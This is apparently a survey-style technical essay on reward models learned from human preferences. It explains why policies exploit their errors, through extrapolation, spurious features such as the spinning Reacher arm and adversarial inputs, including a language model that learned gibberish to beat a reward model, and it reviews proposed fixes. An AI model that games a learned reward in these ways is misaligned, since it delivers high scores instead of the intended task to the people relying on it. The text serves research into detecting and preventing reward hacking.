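Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network computes a piecewise-linear function. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight line from the origin through any point eventually enters one region and never leaves it, so from there on the output rises or falls at a constant rate, or stays flat.

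A classifier's confidence in one class therefore approaches 100% along almost every such line, under a condition that ordinary networks meet. So a success classifier could become almost certain of success in states unlike any in its labelled set. Hein and colleagues point out that checking the classifier's confidence would not reveal the problem, because the confidence is itself wrong.

A ReLU network's predictions can become nearly linear very close to the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions just outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. The networks extrapolated well only when the true function was also nearly linear in every direction away from the origin. Even for a fully linear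 function, they needed training data in all directions to extrapolate well.

A one-dimensional example shows how a policy can exploit this. An agent stands at position x on a line, and its true reward is −|x − 1|, so it should go to x = 1 and stay there. Labels exist only between x = 0 and x = 0.9, where the true reward equals x − 1. A predictor that has learned the line x − 1 fits every label exactly, but at x = 3 it predicts a reward of +2 when the true reward is −2. An agent that spends 100 steps at x = 3 has a predicted return of 200 and a true return of −200. If it spends them at x = 1, both returns are 0. The feeding robot's predictor had much the same fault, with the patient's mouth as the target instead of x = 1.

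A ReLU network could also have represented the true reward, as x − 1 − 2 max(0, x − 1). This function fits the labels as well as the straight line does, and a single label at x = 2 would have ruled out the line. The engineer could also have given the network the distance to the target, d = |x − 1|, instead of x. The labels would then cover distances from 0.1 to 1 and lie on the line −d, which gives the correct reward everywhere, including at x = 3. But the engineer would already need to know that the reward depends on this distance.

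*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often converge to a constant instead of continuing in a straight line. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. If the labels in the example are evenly spread and the loss is squared error, that guess is the average label, −0.55. The prediction at x = 3 is then still 1.45 too high, but it is lower than the −0.1 predicted at the edge of the labelled range, so the agent has no reason to go there. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats straight-line extrapolation and convergence to a constant as separate regimes, with convergence occurring where the network's internal representation is bounded.

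The theorem by Hein and colleagues also requires inputs that can grow without limit. It doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie in a fixed range. It is therefore probably a better guide to predictors that use positions and speeds than to those that use camera images.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose output is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples and fades to zero far from them. A classifier of this kind has low confidence there, as it should, but a reward predictor of this kind isn't necessarily safe. In the one-dimensional example, all the labelled rewards are negative, so a predicted reward of zero at x = 3 would be higher than any of them, and the agent would go there.

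### The two-room experiment

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. A program with access to the true reward compared 2,500 pairs of 30-step clips, picking the preferred clip at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. A tenth of the comparisons used clips of random behaviour, and the rest used clips from a policy trained alongside the predictor. This policy usually stayed inside, so the labelled clips showed little of the outside room.

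The researchers then ran a retraining test, in which they froze the predictor, derived a new policy from it, and measured that policy's true return. They calculated the new policy directly instead of training it by trial and error, so poor exploration could not cause a failure. With a single network as the predictor, some of the new policies across 20 random seeds did much better than the policy that had learned alongside the predictor, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero. McKinney and colleagues trace the failures to spuriously high rewards that the network gave to cells outside the labelled data.

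The network received the agent's position as a list of 400 numbers, one per cell, with a 1 for the current cell and 0 for the rest. In this format, neighbouring cells are no more alike than distant ones, so straight-line extrapolation doesn't explain these errors. Each cell has its own weights in the first layer, and gradient training changes a weight only when its input isn't zero. The first-layer weights of a cell that appears in no clip therefore keep their random starting values. Training does change the later layers, which turn those values into a predicted reward, and in some cells that reward is high by chance.

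McKinney and colleagues then used the average of five networks, each trained on a random resample of the comparisons. Every new policy did at least as well as the original policy that had learned alongside its predictor. Averaging made little difference to the original policies, so evaluating only those would not have revealed the improvement.

Averaging works because the five networks make different errors in the same cell. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation s, the average's error has standard deviation 0.45s. Among 200 outside cells, the largest error would typically be about 2.7s for one network and 1.2s for the average of five. If the predicted reward inside is 2s above the typical prediction outside, the outside cell with the highest prediction scores above the inside room under the single network but below it under the average.

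Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share. If five networks all continue the line x − 1, their average prediction at x = 3 is still +2. Even if their errors only have a correlation of 0.9, the average of five is almost as variable as a single network. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for language models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. McKinney and colleagues, who also saw retrained policies fail on a simulated running robot, caution that ensembles may not solve the problem at a larger scale.

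### Why overestimates attract policies

Let m be the highest predicted reward among the labelled states, and suppose the agent can stay in the state that has it. If the predictor gives every unlabelled state m or less, no policy can get more than m per step in predicted reward, so staying is optimal once the agent is there, however wrong the predictor is about the other states. For leaving to be optimal, an error has to raise some state's predicted reward above m. With discounting, it has to be far enough above m to make up for the lower predicted rewards on the way. For example, if the predicted reward is 1 in the labelled state and 0 along the way, and γ is 0.99, a state 40 steps away needs a predicted reward of about 1.5.

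The threshold is different if the agent can't stay in the best labelled state. If a task gives a reward only once, on completion, an unlabelled loop can have a higher predicted return with a much smaller reward per step, as in the earlier loop example. An overrated state can also have a higher predicted return because it is closer to the start than the best labelled one.

Many prediction errors never meet the conditions for exploitation. In a grid-world experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the predictor learned a different rule from the true one, and adding a second goal block to the grid distorted its outputs. The policy trained on those outputs still performed well.

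An agent that learns by trial and error must also reach the overrated state before it can exploit the error. This is easy in the one-dimensional example, because the predicted reward keeps rising as the agent moves right, including past x = 1. In the two-room grid, a cell whose predicted reward is wrongly high may have neighbours with low predicted rewards, so nothing guides the agent towards it. If the agent can reach the cell only by one particular sequence of ten moves, with four options at each move, acting at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. The same predictor could therefore seem reliable with one training algorithm and fail with another that explores more.

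When the reward predictor underestimates a state's reward, the effect is less visible than when it overestimates it. The policy avoids a good state and does something acceptable instead, so neither its behaviour nor its predicted return looks strange. The policy also produces no clips of the state it avoids, so collecting more labels of its behaviour doesn't correct the error.

The loss can still be large when the starting policy already relies on the underrated behaviour. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons without a separate predictor. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option truly worth 1 less than another still has a 27% chance of winning a comparison between them. When an option appears in only one comparison, that result can decide how the method treats it. They prove that several common methods can make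 a policy worse even if it starts out as the best possible. In some problems with just three options, the policy loses more than a tenth of the reward range with a probability of at least 9.9%. The starting policy in these problems often chose a good option that the data rarely covered, and training on a comparison that this option lost by chance made the policy much less likely to choose it.

Labels can also lower the predicted reward of unlabeled states relative to labeled ones. In a grid world containing tomatoes, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) started from a reference policy that visited only three of the tomato cells. Training with the ordinary preference loss gave high predicted rewards to this policy's moves. The new policy copied those moves and never explored the tomatoes on the other side of the grid. The paper's own method encourages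 training to correct wrongly ranked pairs only by lowering predicted rewards, which keeps the predictor optimistic about unexplored states. This optimism helps only if someone labels what the policy does in those states, because otherwise the overestimates remain.

### A familiar state reached by an unfamiliar route

An agent can reach a state that appears in many labelled clips through a sequence of actions that appears in none of them. Whether this is extrapolation depends on the predictor's input. If the input is only the current state, the predicted reward for that state is the same as in the labelled clips, but the predicted total for the route can still be wrong. In the earlier example, a route that visits D without E contains only states from the labelled clips, but the labels did not determine how to split the reward between D and E. The labelled clips therefore have to cover the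 combinations of states that a policy can visit, as well as the individual states.

If the judge cares about the route itself, for example whether a robot moved gently, a predictor that receives only the current state can't represent the judge's preference. The error comes from missing information rather than extrapolation, so more labels wouldn't fix it. If the engineer adds the action to the input, the predictor has to extrapolate whenever a familiar state is combined with a new action.

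The route to a state also matters when the agent can't see the whole state, because an unfamiliar route could give it a mistaken belief about a familiar state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a predictor whose input is a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The predicted reward is the average of the rewards for those states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a drawer is worth 1 if it contains a diamond and 0 if it is empty. If the agent's model of the world leads it to believe there is a 90% chance that the drawer contains a diamond, the predicted reward is 0.9 even when the drawer is empty.

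A language model's state is the prompt and all the text so far. Two different sequences of words therefore never lead to the same state, and one unusual word makes every later state new.

### Error and distance from the labels

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward predictor's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on data like its labelled set and on the optimised policy's behaviour. Dai and colleagues measured something close to this in language models. They estimated which next words could occur in the labelled set and called a response unsupported if it contained any word outside that range. They paired responses generated during training with the original model's answers to the same prompts, and used a stronger reward model instead of a human to judge which was better. The predictor picked the better response in 75.91% of pairs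 when the responses were supported, but in only 58.10% when they were unsupported. Guessing would get 50%. Unsupported responses became more common during training. These accuracies don't show how often the predictor overrated the worse response by enough to influence the policy.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a continuous measure of distance from the starting policy's responses in the predictor's internal representation. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the predictor were consistently outliers. Because the distance is not measured from the labelled set, the result mainly links exploitation to how far the policy has moved.

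*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found a case where distance from the labelled data failed as a warning. Language models trained with stronger KL penalties gave responses closer to the centre of the predictor's training data, but an ensemble of predictors disagreed more about those responses. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to the low diversity of the responses. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because the predictors can all give the same wrong answer. The distance measure is also crude, because a response can be close to the average of the labelled examples without being close to any one of them.

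## Features that accompany reward without causing it

A predictor that relies on a feature correlated with reward gives the right scores as long as the feature and the reward occur together. A policy trained on those scores may learn to produce the feature without doing the task if that is easier, and the scores are then wrong.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every labelled pair contrasts a large red box with a small blue one, and the judge always prefers the large box. Both "larger is better" and "red is better" fit these labels, but they lead to opposite choices between a large blue box and a small red one.

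Suppose a predictor adds *a* to a clip's score if the box is large and *b* if it is red. In every labelled pair, the judge chose a clip of a large red box over one of a small box of another colour. The chosen clip therefore scores *a* + *b* more, and the training loss depends only on this sum. A predictor with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0 has the same loss as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4. If the colours are swapped, the large box's score minus the small box's is *a* − *b*, which is 4 for the first predictor and −4 for the second. More pairs of the original kind can't distinguish the two predictors, whether used for training or testing.

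The rule the predictor learns then depends on details unrelated to the judge's reasons. If a and b both start at zero, gradient training raises them equally, and the predictor gives a large blue box the same score as a small red one. But if the colour input varies twice as much as the size input, its weight grows twice as fast and multiplies a difference twice as large, so colour accounts for four fifths of the predicted lead. This predictor gives the small red box a higher score than the large blue one.

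Hwang and colleagues tested preference predictors in a simulation with two cubes on a table. In training, the larger cube was always the same colour. When the task was to pick up the larger cube, an ordinary predictor that received state variables ranked 98% of familiar pairs correctly, but only 54% of pairs with swapped colours. With camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the predictor usually favoured the smaller cube when the colours were swapped. When the task was to push the larger cube, however, the predictor that used state variables still ranked almost 99% of the swapped pairs correctly.

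Extrapolation errors arise because the labels give no information about some states. The colour rule can still predict reward correctly for boxes and movements that no label covered, as long as large boxes are still red. It starts to make errors when size and colour no longer go together, which the policy can cause during training. The two problems often occur together, because a policy that separates a feature from the reward usually also reaches unlabelled states. But more labels from the same source reduce extrapolation errors without correcting the colour rule.

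### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues studied this failure in simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced some of its actions with random ones, at rates from 0 to 100%. This gave them 324 episodes whose quality ranged from good to very poor. They used the true return to compute a preference label for each of the 52,326 pairs of episodes.

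The predictors ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly in Reacher, 97.6% in Feeding and 92.8% in Itch Scratching. The researchers then trained a policy on each predictor for a million steps and compared it with one trained on the true reward. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Task | Policy trained on | Success rate | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Predictor | 10% | −42.7 | 45.0 |
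| Reacher | True reward | 83% | −5.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | Predictor | 60% | −27.4 | 277.2 |
| Feeding | True reward | 99% | 128.9 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | Predictor | 1% | −47.2 | 16.6 |
| Itch Scratching | True reward | 97% | 248.4 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the predictor has the lower true return and the higher predicted return, so all three pass the two-part test for exploitation. High test accuracy did not reveal the failures, because the test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training pairs and so contained the same correlations. Smaller labelled sets did not prevent the failures.

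The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward in this task penalizes only distance to the target and torque. In the labelled episodes, however, high angular velocity was slightly correlated with high reward, and the predictor had learned a small positive weight on velocity. Suppose this weight adds 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in the labelled episodes stay below 10. Velocity then adds less than 0.1 per step, which is too little to reverse many comparisons, but a policy that spins at a speed of 200 gets an extra 2 per step. The predictor correctly ranked episodes in which the arm only folded below those in which it reached the target, but it gave its highest scores to an arm that folded and spun.

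The feeding robot is harder to classify. Its predictor gave higher reward for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, and its policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. The spoon's position relative to the mouth does cause reward, so the predictor was using a relevant input. But it used that input in the wrong form, as one signed coordinate that only correlates with reward. An engineer who checked only which inputs the predictor used would not have found the error.

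The scratching robot's predictor also relied on signed distance, and it put too much weight on the movements of two joints. The resulting policy held the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in a circle. A scratch requires the tool to touch the target with limited force, far enough from the previous point of contact. The predictor's inputs contained this information, but it did not learn the combination, even when Tien and colleagues enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs and used perfect labels. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that simple correlations, which involve a few variables and hold throughout an episode, kept the predictor from learning a rule in which each variable matters only in some contexts.

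The result was different for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the predictor's inputs. With the full labelled set, the policy trained on the predictor was still poor, with a true return of 1,237 compared with 3,447 for the competent policy. But the predictor ranked the two policies correctly, scoring the poor one at 191 and the competent one at 816. The reinforcement learning had therefore failed, and more careful training on the same predictor might well have worked.

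### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and hidden causes

Many of the inputs in these tasks were irrelevant to the reward. In Reacher, they included the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed all the irrelevant inputs, the policies improved drastically, and the more they left in, the worse the policies became. Removing irrelevant inputs also slightly raised accuracy on held-out pairs, so the labels must have contained some evidence against the false features. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the faulty coordinate was not one of them.

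The researchers also simulated imperfect judges. One chose between episodes at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of an episode, one skipped pairs in which both episodes were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The predictors' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained on them became much worse. The random judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and its predictor was at least as accurate on test data as the one trained on perfect labels. In some cases, a predictor with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

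Noise may do so much damage because it obscures the few labels that could show a rule is false. Suppose one labelled pair in 50 swaps the usual colours, showing a large blue box and a small red one. With perfect labels, the size rule gets every pair right and the colour rule gets 98%. If the judge answers 3% of pairs wrongly, the size rule gets 97% right and the colour rule 95%. Pairs that contradict the size rule are now more common than pairs with swapped colours, so the swapped pairs are harder for a network to distinguish from labelling errors. Consistent with this, noise was especially damaging in Feeding when irrelevant inputs were also present.

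Policies did even worse when the predictor could not observe a cause of the reward. When the feeding robot's predictor could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in only 4% of episodes. With the food visible, the success rate in this comparison was 97%, higher than in the main experiment. A policy with the same restricted inputs reached 99% when it trained on the true reward, so the policy itself did not need to observe the food. Without the food as an input, the predictor put more weight on distance to the mouth and on irrelevant variables such as a joint angle.

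### Features that the policy cannot change

A correlated feature can also ruin training even if the agent can't exploit it. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a method in which the reward comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish an expert's observations from the agent's. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an observation comes from the expert. The discriminator keeps training as the agent learns. At first, it can distinguish the expert from the agent by how well they do the task. As the agent improves, that difference shrinks, and differences irrelevant to the task become more reliable for telling the two apart.

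A simulated arm learned to lift a red block from 100 human demonstrations. A version of the method that cut episodes short, so that the agent's data contained few successes, scored about 165 out of 200. When the researchers put two extra blocks on the table, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the demonstrations. It gave these demonstrations values close to 1 but rated 25 new ones below 0.5, as though they came from the agent. When the researchers started the agent's training episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so that position no longer identified the expert, the agent did much better.

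The agent could not choose where the blocks stood at the start, so it could not gain reward from the discriminator's error. Instead, the reward stopped depending on what the agent did. A policy can exploit spinning speed because it controls the arm, but the danger with a feature it can't control is losing the signal about the task. Generic regularisation, which discourages complicated rules, may not help. Żołna and colleagues point out that the irrelevant rule is often easier to learn, in which case regularisation makes the problem worse.

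### Measuring distance from the true reward

In experiments where the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the predictor directly. EPIC, a measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this for a chosen set of states and actions. It first removes potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy, and then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards. The distance is

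√((1 − ρ)/2),

so 0 means that the rewards agree apart from scale, 0.71 means that they are uncorrelated, and 1 means that they are exact opposites.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance between predictor and true reward both on the labelled behaviour and on the behaviour that occurred while the policy trained:

| Predictor | Distance on labelled behaviour | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
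|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on labelled behaviour, with a correlation of about 0.91, but had no correlation with it on the policy's behaviour. Noisy labels produced the same reversal on a smaller scale. In both cases, an engineer who chose the predictor with the smaller distance on labelled data would have picked the one further from the true reward on the policy's behaviour. The differences due to noise are small and come from only three runs, so they are weaker evidence than the collapse of the larger network.

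Hiding the food produced no reversal. The predictor that couldn't observe the food was already far from the true reward on the labelled behaviour, so the distance correctly indicated a problem. Missing information causes errors throughout the data, whereas a correlated feature causes few errors until the correlation breaks.

### Reading the predictor with saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly each input affects the reward predictor's output, and making one doesn't require the true reward. Researchers can compute the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to each input, or blur one region of an image at a time and record how much the prediction changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used both methods on predictors fitted by regression to the true reward.

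In one grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears at random in one of two corners. The reward predictor received an image from before each step and one from after it. Computing the true reward requires both, because the earlier image shows where the goal was and the later one shows whether the agent has covered it. But a saliency map showed that the predictor depended almost entirely on the later image. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since an agent that covers the block also hides it.

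They tested the guess with pictures they made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the predictor gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal block, it gave a reward close to 0, although the agent was covering one of the two. A policy trained on this predictor still did well in a world with two goals. They point out that the policy would fail badly in a world containing an object that makes all goal blocks vanish, because the agent would earn predicted reward by going to that object.

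In the Atari game Seaquest, the map showed that the predictor relied on the score display, where it only had to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step after the reward, so the predictor couldn't use it this way and relied mainly on the position of the ball.

A saliency map can reveal that a reward predictor relies on a feature that doesn't cause reward, without showing how much this will harm the policy. When the researchers removed the score display from Seaquest, the predicted rewards became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the policy trained on predicted rewards scored 712 and the one trained on the true reward scored 1,746. The paper attributes the mismatch to saliency methods treating all changes in output as equally important. For example,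 multiplying every reward by ten greatly changes the output without affecting the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the output only slightly but completely change the policy.

The Reacher arm illustrates the opposite danger. The map showed only a slight dependence on angular velocity, but this dependence mattered because speeds varied enormously in the policy's own episodes, as Tien and colleagues plotted alongside the map. An engineer would not have had that range before training a policy and could easily have dismissed the weight as negligible.

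### Removing the feature

If engineers know that an input is irrelevant, they can withhold it from the predictor. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* recommends removing the score display when testing reward learning in Atari games, and removing irrelevant inputs largely solved the problem in Reacher. But an engineer who mistakenly removes an input that causes reward creates the same problem as the hidden food, and the feeding robot needs the coordinate that its predictor misused.

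*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer form of removal for rewards learned from demonstrations. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 state variables matter. Training keeps the other variables, but adds random noise to each in turn and penalises any change in the predicted reward. If the language model marks a relevant variable as irrelevant, the predictor can still use it despite the penalty. In simulation and on a real robot that handed over a coffee mug, the method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learned rewards from language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

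Engineers who don't know which features are irrelevant may still have examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the expert nor the agent has made progress on the task by then, so anything that distinguishes their frames is irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classified at least half of these frames correctly, training pushed it to classify them wrongly. With the extra blocks on the table, this raised the agent's score from about 30 to about 180. The method works only if the irrelevant difference is visible in the chosen frames, so it would probably miss a feature that appears only later in an episode, such as a spinning arm.

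### Labels that break the correlation

One labelled pair with a large blue box and a small red one is enough to give the two rules different losses. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six grid-world tasks to study how a predictor might get such labels from a fixed store of episodes. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. Still water is a sign of success in episodes where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, but a policy can produce still water by stopping anywhere.

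The method chooses which recorded episodes the judge sees. It keeps a probability distribution over the predictor's weights and selects the episode whose rank would most reduce its uncertainty about them. The judge's answers place that episode in a sorted list, and its position implies a comparison with every other episode in the list. Of 25 runs, 2 produced policies that failed, compared with 6 of 25 when the comparisons used random pairs. The reported p-value is 0.082, so chance could explain the difference. Random comparison needed about ten times as much data to become equally consistent. Every method did poorly on one of the six tasks, which required the agent to go to a particular door.

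Selecting comparisons can expose a false rule only if the stored episodes contain exceptions to it, such as still water away from the goal. One of the tasks therefore adds obstacles that sometimes stop the agent in random cells while it collects episodes. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) goes further and has the agent create the missing cases. Its method fits a causal model to recorded episodes, rewards the agent for behaviour that would expose false links in the model, and refits the model to the new data.

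Language-model developers can create training examples in which a feature that usually accompanies reward does not earn it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality. It also pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. If the predictor has learned to reward bullet points, these ties train it to reward them only when the answer addresses the question.

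New labels don't always solve the problem. Tien and colleagues repeatedly labelled episodes from their trained policy and refitted the predictor, but the resulting policies remained poor. The new labels might rule out one false rule while leaving others that fit all the labels.

### Reasons and invariance across sources

A judge can also state why one clip is better. In the method of Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, each label comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the predictor turns each clip into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it. Training makes the part along ψ account for the judge's choice. A stricter version also penalises the predictor if the reward it predicts from the remainder differs between the clips.

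For picking up the larger cube, the stricter version trained on two tasks raised accuracy on colour-swapped pairs from 54% to 82% with state variables and from 17% to 71% with images. Trained on four tasks with images, it reached at least 96% on each task. Giving the ordinary predictor ten times as many labels of the same kind helped only marginally. When only a quarter of the labels came with reasons, accuracy on the swapped pairs with state variables was still 78%.

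The network can't learn from the words alone which pixels represent size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could encode colour in the part of φ that points along ψ and fit the labels equally well. The experiments combined tasks in which the larger cube was red with tasks in which it was blue, all with the same reason, and this variation probably matters a great deal. Without any reasons, combining the four image tasks raised the ordinary predictor's accuracy on swapped pairs from 17% to 53% for picking up the cube. All these results come from simulations in which a program supplied correct reasons, but people might give vague or mistaken ones.

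Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, use variation between experts instead of stated reasons. They keep each expert's demonstrations separate and look for a reward that fits all of them equally well. To the usual loss L for each expert they add the penalty

λ (dL/dw)², evaluated at w = 1,

where w multiplies the predictor's output. The penalty is zero when no rescaling of the output would improve the fit for that expert.

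The box example shows why this can work, with groups of comparisons in place of experts. If the judge makes a mistake in 10% of comparisons, size predicts 90% of answers in every group, and the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in each. Suppose large boxes are always red in one group but only three quarters of the time in another. Colour then predicts 90% of answers in the first group and 70% in the second, so the best-fitting differences are 2.2 and 0.8. A single colour weight can't fit both groups, so the colour rule incurs a penalty. If large boxes were always red in both groups, neither rule would incur a penalty and the method could not separate them.

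Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the penalty by training new policies on the learned rewards after changing the physics of simulated walking and running robots, such as their mass. Policies trained with the penalty generally earned more true reward, most clearly for the more complex robots. When the researchers varied the size of the change in mass, the penalty improved results for three of the five robots and did not worsen them for the other two. They chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot and reported results for the best settings, so the gains are probably larger than an engineer without access to the true reward would get.

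### A penalty that the policy exploited

False features cause harm when the policy departs from the labelled behaviour, so engineers might penalise it for departing. Tien and colleagues tried this with a KL penalty. They could not calculate the divergence exactly, because a robot's policy gives the probability of each action but not of each resulting state. Instead, they trained a discriminator to distinguish labelled behaviour from behaviour that occurs during reinforcement learning, used its output to estimate the divergence, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the predicted reward.

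The researchers tried penalties of four strengths, from 0.01 to 10, and the policies performed worse than without a penalty. The discriminator had been trained beforehand and was not updated, so it was another frozen predictor with its own errors. The policy could now gain reward through behaviour that the discriminator mistook for labelled behaviour, as well as behaviour that the reward predictor overrated. This result does not show that penalties fail when engineers can compute them exactly, as they can for language models, where both policies assign a known probability to every response.

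## Adversarial inputs that a policy can produce

A reward predictor can also make errors on adversarial inputs. A change δ to a state s is adversarial if s and s + δ have the same true reward but very different predicted rewards. This definition includes the spinning arm, because the true reward in that task doesn't depend on speed. A stricter definition also requires the change to be too small for a person to notice. *Gimitest* (2026) traces adversarial inputs of this stricter kind to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2014 that imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Leike and colleagues say it is unclear how to define such changes rigorously for inputs in general.

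### Small changes that add up

Images contain so many numbers that changes too slight to see can have a large combined effect on the predicted reward. For example, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1. A simple predictor could multiply each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Raising the numbers with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 would then increase the predicted reward by 1.23. Random changes of the same size would typically change the prediction by only about 0.01, because most of their effects cancel out.

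Real networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly over very small input changes. *Gimitest* describes how Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, the derivative of a classifier's loss with respect to each input, to find adversarial changes quickly. In 2017, Huang and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning, with an attacker altering a policy's observations to make it perform worse. With a reward predictor, the policy itself may produce the adversarial input and gain reward from the error.

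### Inputs that a policy can reach

A policy can produce an adversarial input only through its actions, whereas someone with access to an image file can change every pixel separately. Leike and colleagues think an agent might produce such an input if its environment is complex enough.

Small movements of a robot arm with seven joints can change the camera image in only seven independent directions out of 12,288. If those directions were unrelated to the predictor's weights, the best joint movement would raise the predicted reward only about 2% as much as the best pixel change of the same overall size. But the predictor learned from images of the arm, so its output depends strongly on how the joints move. The policy can therefore influence the predicted reward, but mainly by moving the arm in ways that a person can see.

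The constraint is much weaker for other policies. A language model chooses every word of the response that the predictor scores, and an image generator sets every pixel. A robot that can rearrange many loose objects is in between.

### Trial and error compared with gradient search

Many policies learn by trial and error. A standard way to update them uses

∇J = average of [R̂(τ) Σ ∇ log π(a|s)],

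where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the sum covers the steps of episode τ, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's weights. This makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The predictor contributes only the number R̂(τ), so the update contains no information about which detail of a state raised the score.

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can also use the predictor's gradient. If s′ is the state that the model predicts after action a, then

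dR̂/da = (dR̂/ds′)(ds′/da).

The first factor measures how each part of the state affects the predicted reward, and the second measures how the action affects the state. If no action affects some detail of the state, the second factor is zero, and the planner can't exploit the predictor's sensitivity to that detail. Trajectory optimisation uses this calculation to improve a whole sequence of actions without trying them in the real environment. However, the second factor comes from the learned model, so errors in the model can lead the planner towards states that it can't reach in the real environment.

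In the image example, one gradient calculation gives the effect of each of the 12,288 numbers. A search that changed one number at a time would need 12,288 evaluations for the same information. Trial and error is therefore poorly suited to finding patterns that require many precise changes, but it can still find large errors when the policy controls the whole input. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a language model that received only the predictor's scores learned to write meaningless text. By the final evaluation, 100% of its responses scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, compared with about 1% before training.

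*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) compared gradient-based search with trial and error on a model that generates an image by removing noise in steps. The reward came from a predictor of beauty that other researchers had fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For the prompt "wolf", images from the original generator scored 5.95 on average. Guiding each image with the predictor's gradient raised the average to 6.14, while reinforcement learning raised it to 6.63 after 20,000 scores. A policy can therefore raise its score considerably without the gradient, though some of the increase may reflect better images. The comparison doesn't show that trial and error is generally the better search, because it used only one prompt and the gradient method adjusted single images without retraining the generator.

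### Finding overrated behaviour before a policy does

Engineers can use gradient search to look for a predictor's errors before training a policy on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first fit a model of the environment to recorded behaviour. They then search for a sequence of states and actions τ that maximises

R̂(τ) + λ log p(τ),

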